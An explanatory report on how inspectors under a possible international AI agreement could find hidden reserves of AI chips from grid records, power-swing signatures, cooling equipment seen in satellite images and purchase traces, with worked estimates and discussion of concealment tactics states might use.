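# Detecting Hidden Reserves of AI Chips from Electricity, Cooling, Purchases and Shipping Records

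## What a hidden chip reserve is and what could reveal it

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include NVIDIA's H100 and B200 and Google's TPU. Developing a leading AI model takes thousands of them. Because the chips are costly and only a few firms can make them, several research groups have proposed international agreements that would restrain AI by limiting and monitoring them. Under such an agreement, each state or company would report the chips it has, and the reported chips would be its declared holdings. Any chips it does not report form a hidden reserve, whether they are running, idle or in storage.

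### Why a cap on chips needs a search

A cap binds only the parties that report honestly, unless someone can find the chips that others leave out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic under present conditions. Each party would file a register of its chip clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and update it every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register until the treaty's technical body had overseen their destruction. Inspectors can count the chips at a registered site, but the register doesn't show where unregistered chips are, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and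 China each to assume that the other is hiding some.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two jobs. One is to check that declared computing did what its owner says it did. The other is to check that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that verification depends on the search for hidden capacity, because without it inspectors see only what the parties volunteer. They add that if the parties can track every new chip from the factory onward, the search has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts.

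*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China, takes a more relaxed view of hidden chips than Scher and colleagues do. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize the proposal, about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that their owners could declare, and a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. Scher and colleagues hold that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Which view is right seems to depend on the agreement, because a covert project falls behind only if declared projects keep advancing. If an agreement has stopped them, one percent of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips would still leave a covert project with about 200,000.

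No international agreement capped chip stocks as of early December 2026. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). In November, they agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips. Chips remained in dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking Washington to support international tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). But Trump has rejected a slowdown,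 and according to Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026), even the executive who proposed one concedes that a verifiable US–China limit may not be achievable.

Nobody has yet searched for undeclared AI chips under a treaty, so most of the evidence comes from the enforcement of US export controls and from open-source tracking of data centers. Enforcement has produced criminal cases with documents that describe how buyers got chips past the rules. The research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to find large data centers, which Koopmanschap and Barten say house 15 percent of the world's AI chips. Both bodies of evidence are skewed, because the enforcement files cover smugglers who were caught and Epoch AI looked for buildings large and conspicuous enough to confirm from public sources.

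### From chips to megawatts

AI chips run in servers. NVIDIA's DGX H100 server holds eight H100 chips, two ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Servers sit in cabinets called racks, which typically hold four DGX H100s each, according to NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications*. A cluster is a set of servers wired together so they can work on one task.

Chips differ widely in speed, so researchers add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). Scher and colleagues define one H100e as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is the speed of one H100. A chip twice as fast counts as two, so a total in H100e can differ from the number of chips. The measure also ignores memory, which matters in training, though Scher and colleagues judge that it matters less than speed.

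NVIDIA (2024) puts the maximum draw of a DGX H100 at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip. For 100,000 chips that makes

$$\frac{10.2\ \text{kW}}{8} \times 100{,}000 = 127.5\ \text{MW} \approx 130\ \text{MW}.$$

This is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment itself uses. The whole site uses more, and most of the extra goes to cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by its IT power. For example, at a PUE of 1.2, a cluster with 130 MW of IT power needs 156 MW from the grid or on-site generators.

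The 130 MW figure is approximate. It assumes every server draws its maximum power, which raises the estimate, but it leaves out network switches and storage, which lowers it. The chips are only part of the load. The board that carries the eight H100s typically draws 5.6 kW, according to NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*. Koopmanschap and Barten round to 1 kW per chip, which would put the same cluster at 100 MW.

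Newer chips also do more arithmetic per watt, so 100,000 H100e of a later generation needs less than 130 MW. This makes it harder for an inspector to estimate a site's computing capacity from its power draw, because a site that draws 130 MW might hold well over 100,000 H100e.

### One reserve in three forms

Suppose a state holds 100,000 undeclared H100s. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16, the chips would cost a little over $3 billion. Their draft treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The reserve could exceed that limit in under three hours, and complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about four months, if the chips compute with 8-bit numbers and reach half their top speed. Scher and colleagues assume this for small clusters, but it is probably optimistic for a large one.

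In a single data center, the reserve fills 12,500 servers in some 3,100 racks and draws its 130 MW at one address.

If the same servers are spread over 100 sites of 1,000 chips each, each site draws about 1.3 MW. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* describes a standard cluster of 31 to 127 servers, and 1,000 chips need 125, so such a site is not unusual. One site alone would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. All 100 together would be faster, depending on how well their owner can link them.

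The reserve draws no power in a warehouse, but it also can't train any models until someone builds a facility to run it. A DGX H100 weighs 130 kilograms, so the whole stock would weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes. Each system takes up about 0.15 cubic meters. Stacked three meters high without packaging, the stock would cover about 640 square meters, or one and a half basketball courts.

### Signatures of use and traces of acquisition

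A signature is an effect of holding or running chips that an outsider can measure. Running chips have strong signatures because they turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A utility can meter the power, and satellite images may show the cooling equipment. These signatures are especially useful because they indicate where the chips are. An owner can weaken them, for instance by generating power on site so that it never passes through the public grid's meters, but the facility must still release the heat.

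Chips stop drawing power and giving off heat when they are switched off, but the equipment built to serve them remains visible. A substation or a row of chillers looks much the same from above whether the servers are on or off. This equipment is evidence that someone prepared to run chips, but a warehouse that only stores them needs neither a substation nor chillers.

Acquiring chips leaves traces that appear earlier and last longer than those from running them. Someone bought the chips, or the memory and networking parts to make and connect them, then shipped them and filled in a customs form. About $3 billion changed hands. These traces remain even if the chips are switched off. For the warehouse, they are nearly the only evidence, apart from what people involved might disclose.

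Purchase and shipping records are weak evidence of where chips are now. An invoice shows who took delivery, which may be of little help after three resales, and inspectors who learn that 100,000 chips are missing still don't know where to look. Splitting the reserve evenly over 100 sites cuts the power draw at each by a factor of 100 but does not change the total number of chips bought, although the owner can also make the purchases harder to trace by splitting the orders among many buyers.

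### False alarms and missed cases

All of these clues can have innocent explanations. Koopmanschap and Barten list large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines among the places whose steady power draw resembles a data center's. A false positive is an innocent site or shipment that a detection method flags, and a missed case is a real reserve that it fails to flag. Looser criteria reduce missed cases but increase false positives.

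This problem is worse because hidden sites are rare. Suppose the 100 sites are among 10,000 ordinary buildings with similar power use, and a method flags 90 percent of the hidden sites and 5 percent of the ordinary buildings. (These numbers are invented and somewhat optimistic.) The method then flags 90 hidden sites and 500 ordinary buildings, so fewer than one in six flags is correct. It also misses ten hidden sites, which together hold 10,000 H100e.

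The errors also have different consequences. A false positive leads to an inspection and, between rival states, probably a quarrel over the right to inspect. A missed case has no visible effect, because the other parties go on trusting a cap that has already failed.

### How small a reserve the search must find

The difficulty depends heavily on the size at which the rules begin to apply, and proposals set very different thresholds. Scher and colleagues would monitor every cluster above 16 H100e. They count chips as one cluster if the chips share a location, have fast links between them or work on a task together, so three eight-chip servers in one building qualify. They based this threshold on their limits on training. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach the banned 10²⁴.

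Koopmanschap and Barten compare this limit with those of other proposals. Two of these, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025), also restrict computing speed. Each requires licensing at one level and imposes a ban at a higher one. The table converts the limits using the figures above of 989 trillion operations per second and 1.275 kW per H100e.

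| Proposal | Effect above the limit | Limit as written | In H100e, about | IT power, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 | 20 kW |
| *A Narrow Path* | License | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 100 | 130 kW |
| *Keep the Future Human* | License | 10¹⁸ operations per second | 1,000 | 1.3 MW |
| *A Narrow Path* | Prohibition | 10¹⁹ operations per second | 10,000 | 13 MW |
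| *Keep the Future Human* | Prohibition | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 | 130 MW |

The highest limit is more than 6,000 times the lowest. The single data center of 100,000 H100e can perform 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, just under the level Aguirre would prohibit. If regulators count sites separately, each of the 100 smaller sites is also just under the licensing level. To stay under Scher and colleagues' limit, the same owner would have to run 6,250 unconnected sites with two servers each.

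Under a cap on a country's total chip holdings, the other parties would have to decide how large a gap between declared and real holdings they could tolerate. A gap of 100,000 chips could be spread entirely across sites that are each too small to attract notice.

Wherever the limit starts, it will probably have to come down. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a limit of 100,000 H100e would have to shrink to 16 in about eight years to keep guarding against the same systems, which is part of their case for restricting AI research as well as chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of verification to fail as limits are lowered, because they judge that current methods get much worse below 10,000 H100e. At that level, they think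 the methods mostly work if no one is deliberately concealing capacity.

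## Electricity use and grid connections

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak-load PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, so the single data center in the running example, with 130 MW of IT power, would need between 156 and 182 MW in total. An ordinary street connection cannot supply that much, so the owner has to apply for the power and somebody has to build a substation. The application and construction produce evidence well before the first server arrives.

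### Records that appear before the chips run

| Record | Who holds it | When it appears | Can a foreign verifier see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a grid connection | Utility or grid operator | Usually a year or more before operation | Seldom |
| Air permits for turbines and backup generators | State or local environmental agency | Before the owner installs the generators | Often in the United States, less reliably elsewhere |
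| Substation and transmission line | Utility holds the plans | During construction | Yes, by satellite |
| Metered load | Utility | From the first day of operation | Only with the utility's help or by espionage |

Grid operators study a large request before approving it because the new load could overload existing lines and power plants. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 mostly eastern states, proposed in November 2026 to review large loads and new power plants together in a one-year study (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). MISO, which covers much of the central United States, has proposed a 120-day process for loads above 200 MW and new generation in the same zone (Howland, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*, 2026). The running example is slightly too small to qualify for the MISO process.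 Construction takes further months or years.

Outsiders rarely see these requests. Cleanview, a company that tracks more than 10,000 planned US power projects, found no public queue for data centers that it could download. Three people spent most of a summer building a list from state air permits, investor filings, developers' websites and local news, as the company describes in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*.

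US grid authorities are starting to separate computing from other large loads. MISO proposes to classify any load above 50 MW as large, and as "computational" if at least 25 MW of it is IT equipment (Howland, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*, 2026). Federal regulators have approved a proposal for utilities in PJM's territory to report loads of 50 MW or more to a register, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*, 2026). Both thresholds would cover the single data center. But these rules are meant to keep the grid stable, and they rely on customers to be honest about what they plan to run.

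Air permits are easier to get. Nearly every data center has diesel generators for power cuts, and because they pollute, the owner normally needs a permit for them. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often size the backup to cover peak load, so an analyst can estimate the site's power by adding up the generators' capacities. Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have backup much smaller than their load, which makes the estimate too low. Gas turbines need air permits too, and applications often include blueprints, an address and the owner's name. Cleanview found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas permit database. However, some local governments put nothing online, and the rules vary even more between countries.

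Epoch AI, which combines permits with company statements and satellite images, estimated on December 3, 2026 that it had covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. That is well above the 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten cited. The power estimates also agree fairly well. For each building at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. One such building is about as large as the entire example reserve.

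Substations and power lines matter most to a foreign verifier because the host country can't withhold them the way it can withhold paper records. A large American substation is a gray slab covered in boxes and cables. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations are often inside buildings, but the cables still come out. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines feeding aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use amounts of power comparable to large data centers. An owner could bury the line, but the digging would take a long time and be visible. Scher and colleagues think any large data center is unlikely to run on buried lines today.

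### A flat load and its lookalikes

Once the chips are running, the utility's meter records a high load that changes little between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. A company that has spent $3 billion on chips has a strong incentive to keep them busy, and a training run can occupy thousands of them for weeks or months. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), accelerator utilization in training often approaches 80 percent, and at hourly resolution the load resembles that of a large, steady industrial customer. The load from inference, the work of answering users' requests, rises and falls with demand, so a reserve that serves users would fit the flat pattern less well than one that only trains models.

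Other customers with flat loads, besides the lookalikes already mentioned, include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and university campuses, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Ordinary data centers are lookalikes too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many corporate and Chinese sites. At 156 MW there are fewer candidates, since no cold store or telephone exchange uses nearly that much. The remaining candidates are mainly heavy industry, other data centers and large cryptocurrency mines.

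Inspectors can test some of these explanations by checking what enters and leaves the site. An aluminum smelter uses roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, so one drawing 156 MW all year should be shipping out nearly 100,000 tonnes of metal by truck or rail. A cryptocurrency mine has no physical product, so inspectors can't check its output this way.

### What the search for cryptocurrency mines found

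Cryptocurrency mining is probably the closest precedent for a national search for computing load. Miners run large halls of specialized processors around the clock, and the US government has tried to locate them. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, reported 137 mining sites in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). Koopmanschap and Barten give a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, which covers only the 101 sites whose maximum draw EIA could establish. Those sites average about 102 MW, somewhat less than the hidden data center.

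EIA found the sites it counted through trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress, not through power data. Power records played a small part, confirming evidence of mining that EIA already had at five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. Generation at these plants rose sharply from 2021, and a growing share of the electricity was used on site.

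EIA says mines were hard to find because they range from single workstations to huge halls, are scattered among millions of electricity customers, and are moved by their owners to wherever power is cheap. Even after finding a mine, EIA often couldn't learn how much power it used. Most of these mining firms operated openly, in a country with a free press and detailed energy statistics. A state hiding a reserve of chips would presumably be harder to catch.

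Two cryptocurrency mines stand on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, and each could need up to 500 MW. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to visit smelters in case any have been secretly converted into data centers, and Rockdale shows that computing firms do reuse such sites. Miners also cut their electricity use when prices jump, and in Texas they are major participants in a program that pays large customers to do so. A load that stays flat during price spikes is therefore somewhat less likely to be a mine, although some AI data centers may also agree to cut their use.

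In 2024, EIA tried to replace its list with a mandatory monthly survey. A lawsuit by mining companies halted the survey, according to Earthjustice's *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use*, and EIA has since discontinued it. In China, many miners left for the United States after Beijing cracked down on mining in 2021, but EIA cites reports that some may have stayed. If they did, the Chinese government failed to find every mining operation despite its great power over the country's utilities.

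In March 2026, EIA launched voluntary pilot studies of data centers in three regions where it had identified 196 operators (EIA, 2026). In November, it proposed a yearly survey of every US data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity and estimated that about 1,400 would respond (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). EIA acknowledges that no existing source comprehensively measures data centers' energy use. The threshold is low enough to include each of the 100 smaller sites in the running example, at 1.3 MW. But the survey can reach only operators that EIA knows about, and EIA would publish only aggregate results, so a foreign government would see a national total but not the sites' addresses.

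### Power swings during training

Utility billing data usually record energy use over intervals of 15 minutes or an hour, which are too long to show the rapid swings in power draw that most distinguish AI training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then partly pause while they exchange results. Power draw rises and falls with this cycle, which repeats about once a second. The load can change by megawatts within a second, which is rare in older kinds of data center, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026).

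Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a facility's supply cable could detect the regular rhythm that training produces in power use. They simulated a data center in which one training run used 90 percent of the computing power and smaller jobs used the rest. They then replaced the training run with inference, which has no regular rhythm. Their detector splits a five-minute recording into short overlapping pieces, finds which frequencies are strong in each, and looks for a peak that moves only slowly from one piece to the next. It allows for this movement because real training runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links become congested. A simpler detector that looks for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of steady runs but only 23 percent of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately.

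The tracking detector caught at least 96 percent of runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the recordings without a main training run. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A 1 percent rate is too high for continuous use, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings and an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a full day and held false alarms to 0.1 percent per run. At that setting, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise tested. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by a factor of roughly two to four.

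All of the facility data came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues also note that any equipment with a similar cycle triggers the alarm, and that an operator with a large enough battery could flatten the load completely. Mixing training with other work has a smaller effect on the load. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) models shared AI data centers and finds that a mix of queued jobs and inference smooths the total load but leaves sharp short-term changes.

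The bigger limitation for detecting a hidden reserve is that someone must first put a meter on the right building. An inspector could use the technique to determine that a supposed cryptocurrency mine is training AI models, but not to locate the site. Measurements at the chip need even closer access. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy using a probe on a single NVIDIA H200.

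According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), the slower cycles in training loads can excite oscillations in the wider power system. A sensor elsewhere on the same grid might in principle detect a training run at an unmetered site. This is speculative, and tracing an oscillation to one customer would probably be difficult.

### The regional energy balance

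A verifier without access to individual sites can start from the totals for a region. Electricity that enters the region must go somewhere, so

$$\text{unexplained load} = \text{generation} + \text{net imports} - \text{losses} - \text{known consumption}.$$

Losses are the electricity that turns into heat in lines and transformers. A hidden data center on the public grid has a meter, so if the verifier accepts the utility's sales figures as known consumption, the data center is already included and the unexplained load is zero. The balance can reveal the data center only if the records omit it or the verifier limits known consumption to customers whose business it can confirm.

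Take a state the size of Utah. EIA compares 25 terawatt-hours a year with the total electricity use of Utah or West Virginia, which works out to an average of about 2,850 MW. A hidden load of 156 MW would be 5.5 percent of that. This sounds easy to spot, but each term in the balance has its own error. Suppose that the verifier knows generation and net imports to within 14 MW each, or 0.5 percent of the state's load. Losses are 5 percent of the load, and the verifier knows them to within a fifth, or 29 MW. Known consumption is accurate to 2 percent, or 57 MW. (These error rates are assumptions. Utah's real ones may differ.) If the errors are independent, the combined error is

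$$\sqrt{14^2 + 14^2 + 29^2 + 57^2} \approx 67\ \text{MW}.$$

The hidden load is then a bit more than twice the typical error, which is enough to justify a closer look but not an accusation. If known consumption is accurate only to within 5 percent, the combined error rises to about 147 MW, nearly as large as the hidden load.

Five percent may be too optimistic for a foreign verifier, since even EIA could estimate only that Bitcoin miners in the United States used between 25 and 91 terawatt-hours in 2023. The gap between those figures, for a single industry, is equivalent to an average load of about 7,500 MW, almost 50 times that of the example data center. The data center's hidden load is 0.035 percent of average US demand, which is roughly 450,000 MW, and would be too small to notice in national statistics.

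The balance works better on small areas. A load of 156 MW stands out in the figures for a single substation or a rural county, but detailed local figures usually belong to the utility. The method cannot detect unpowered chips stored in a warehouse.

### Ways to weaken the signal

*On-site generation.* Proposals differ on how useful power monitoring is. Scher and colleagues rate it very useful for checking on other states when a site holds at least 10,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner can defeat it fairly easily at any scale by generating power off the grid. They disagree partly because they define monitoring differently. Koopmanschap and Barten mean utility records, while Scher and colleagues also include power lines that satellites can photograph. On-site generation can eliminate both, but the generators still need fuel. At 40 percent efficiency, producing 156 MW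 takes about 900,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day, which requires a pipeline, or about 940,000 liters of diesel a day, which would fill roughly 30 road tankers.

The generators also leave traces. Satellite images of the Abilene site show its gas turbines, and an American owner would need air permits to run them. Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, supply most of the world's large gas turbines, so their order books would be a good place to look for purchases. An owner could avoid them by buying many smaller engines, and a state with its own turbine industry could avoid foreign suppliers. On-site power is also becoming less suspicious as more declared data centers install turbines. Some of the November 2026 proposals that Howland describes include rules for large customers to bring their own generating capacity.

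*Hiding in a power plant.* Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that an evader might put a data center inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment looks normal and the power never reaches the public grid. Reports from EIA's five small plants partly address this, because they separated the electricity the plants generated from the electricity they used themselves. A large nuclear reactor produces around 1,000 MW, so diverting 156 MW would reduce what the plant sends out by about 16 percent. A verifier would need honest figures for both the plant's generation and its own use, or an independent way to measure them.

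Developers often file applications through shell companies whose names outsiders wouldn't recognize. Meta has used Wildcat LLC, and the Stargate permits were under the name Longhorn Data Center. This hides the owner better than the site, because the application still needs a real address and a realistic number of megawatts. Ordinary commercial projects don't stay secret for long, and Cleanview uncovered many of them from public documents. A government, however, could exempt its own project from filing.

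*Speculative requests.* Developers request far more power than they will use, and some file the same project with several utilities. EIA reports that in 2023 the Texas grid operator had requests for 41,000 MW of new cryptocurrency mining and had approved planning studies for 9,000 MW. The requests were four times the capacity EIA could find at existing mines nationwide. A verifier who treated every request as a lead would waste most of their effort. Fees and stricter contracts for large customers should reduce the number of weak requests, but public opposition to data centers, changing state policies and the way utilities earn money are complicating these reforms (Martucci, *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, 2026). Checking satellite images for construction is a simpler way to filter requests, since speculative projects never start building.

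An owner could add the reserve to a declared data center. Suppose the declared chips use 1,000 MW of IT power. At a PUE of 1.2 the site draws 1,200 MW, and at 1.4 it draws 1,400 MW. The 200 MW difference is larger than the entire hidden load, so the owner could attribute the extra power to inefficient cooling. Some operators don't know exactly what is running in their own buildings. Data centers that rent space to several customers often have limited information about power use per rack or server, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). The best way to check is to meter the IT equipment separately from the cooling and have inspectors count the servers. Both require access to the site, which the owner of a declared site may already have granted.

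*Utilities under state control.* A utility's records are doubtful if it answers to the government under suspicion. The utility can easily record a data center as a chemical plant. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy use to test whether the growth figures were inflated. That check assumes that the energy figures are more reliable than the growth figures, which may stop being true once a government knows that inspectors rely on them. Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data fairly readily, because it is less sensitive than most intelligence. This seems plausible for regional totals, but less so for data from the substation that supplies a suspected site. Wasil and colleagues write that a verifier could bypass the utility by obtaining grid data through espionage or by measuring the grid with its own devices. An agreement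 could allow such devices at major substations, and a state that refused them at one substation would give inspectors a reason to visit it.

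## Cooling equipment and waste heat seen from above

A government can falsify its utilities' records, but running chips still turn nearly all their electricity into heat. That heat has to leave the building as fast as the chips produce it, or the servers will shut down. The equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it without permission.

### Where the heat goes

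Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data center with 10,000 H100e that draws about 10 MW and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Its heat output per square meter is

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000\ \text{W}}{2{,}000\ \text{m}^2} = 5{,}000\ \text{W/m}^2,$$

or about five times the power of full sunlight. If the roof had to radiate all of this away, it would need to reach roughly 280 °C.

In practice the roof stays far cooler, because fans and water remove the heat first. If the outgoing air is 10 °C warmer than the incoming air, fans must move about 830 cubic meters of it every second to remove 10 MW. A cooling tower would evaporate about 360 tonnes of water a day to remove the same heat. The warm air and vapor rise and mix with the air above, and thermal satellites mostly see through them. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025)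 explains that such satellites measure the temperature of the surfaces in view.

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni et al., 2026) used 20 years of NASA surface temperatures and found that the land around a data center became about 2 °C warmer, on average, after it opened. Free satellite data might reveal hidden sites anywhere in the world if running chips caused this warming, but calculations by the blogger Masley suggest that they produce too little heat. Keeping the ground 1.5 °C warmer, as the study found 1.6 kilometers from a data center, takes at least 15 watts per square meter. A 100 MW site would supply only 12.5 watts per square meter, even if all its heat went into the ground within that distance. Masley's more realistic estimate is that 2 to 5 percent of the heat reaches the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

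Masley attributes the warming to roofs and pavement, which get much hotter in the sun than the grass they replace. *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), written for the data center advisory firm Uptime Institute, reaches the same conclusion and adds that most of the 8,472 sites were small, at around 10 to 20 MW. Masley admits having no good explanation for why the temperature jumps when a site opens instead of rising gradually during construction. Still, the physics makes waste heat a very unlikely cause, and a new warehouse would probably produce much the same signal.

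### From fans to chips

Ordinary photographs are more useful because they show the cooling equipment itself. Epoch AI starts with a lead, such as a news story, company announcement or social media post, and then searches satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft buildings they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

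The next step is to identify the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans on top, while cooling towers are blocks with a few very large fans. Analysts then count the units and the fans, which takes images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it uses this to estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the number and size of its fans. The IT power follows from

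$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}.$$

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling also has to remove. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The towers' total capacity is 210.5 MW according to the model, and about 212 MW based on a permit for the site.

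To get from power to chips, Epoch AI uses

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}.$$

The server overhead covers the other parts of each server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Including it would raise the running example's IT power from 127.5 MW (130 MW when rounded) to about 145 MW. Outsiders usually don't know which chips a building contains, so Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It then converts the total to H100e using 8-bit speeds, whereas Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speeds. The two measures agree for the H100 but can differ for other chips.

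Each step adds error. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Estimates have been closer in practice. Two were almost exactly right, and the others were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. However, Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those same references, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Epoch AI says its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size.

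If the single data center in the running example used towers like Omaha's, which remove about 30 MW each, it would need around five. An analyst who estimated its IT power at 130 MW should allow for anything from 93 to 182 MW. The number of chips is even less certain, because the number per megawatt also varies between sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page gives 199,000 H100e for 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt, while its *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* page, which covers a much smaller site, implies about 1,250. Combining the two ranges gives between 78,000 and 228,000 H100e.

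That is accurate enough for an undeclared site, where five large cooling towers would justify a visit whatever the exact count. But it can't reliably reveal a reserve that adds 13 percent to a declared 1,000 MW site, because the increase is well within the error. For this case, Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors check the building against its design, partly to rule out hidden rooms.

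Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 American sites. By late 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites in several countries, with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. Most owners weren't hiding these sites, and many had announced them.

Overhead images can miss data centers that no one is trying to hide. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious external fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space. That may well be true for companies that want the newest hardware, but an owner who mainly wants to avoid attention could accept lower density and a bigger building.

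### An automatic search and its 10 MW limit

Searching a whole country for data centers by eye would take a lot of work, so several people have tried to automate it. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, trained a classifier on images from the American Landsat satellites, whose 30-meter pixels are too coarse to show a fan. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

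Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW rests on this single analysis, as they acknowledge. They don't report how many sites were in the sample, and finding every site above 10 MW is much weaker evidence if there were 10 than if there were 500. They say the classifier missed every site below 10 MW. Since it missed only four sites, the sample apparently had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real limit could be anywhere in that range. They also don't report the false alarm rate, which would matter just as much in a search of millions of buildings.

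It is reasonable to expect a detection limit somewhere near 10 MW, because cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. Smaller data centers use the same cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets. Among US commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of the rest. A row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters is therefore unusual, and a classifier can learn to detect it.

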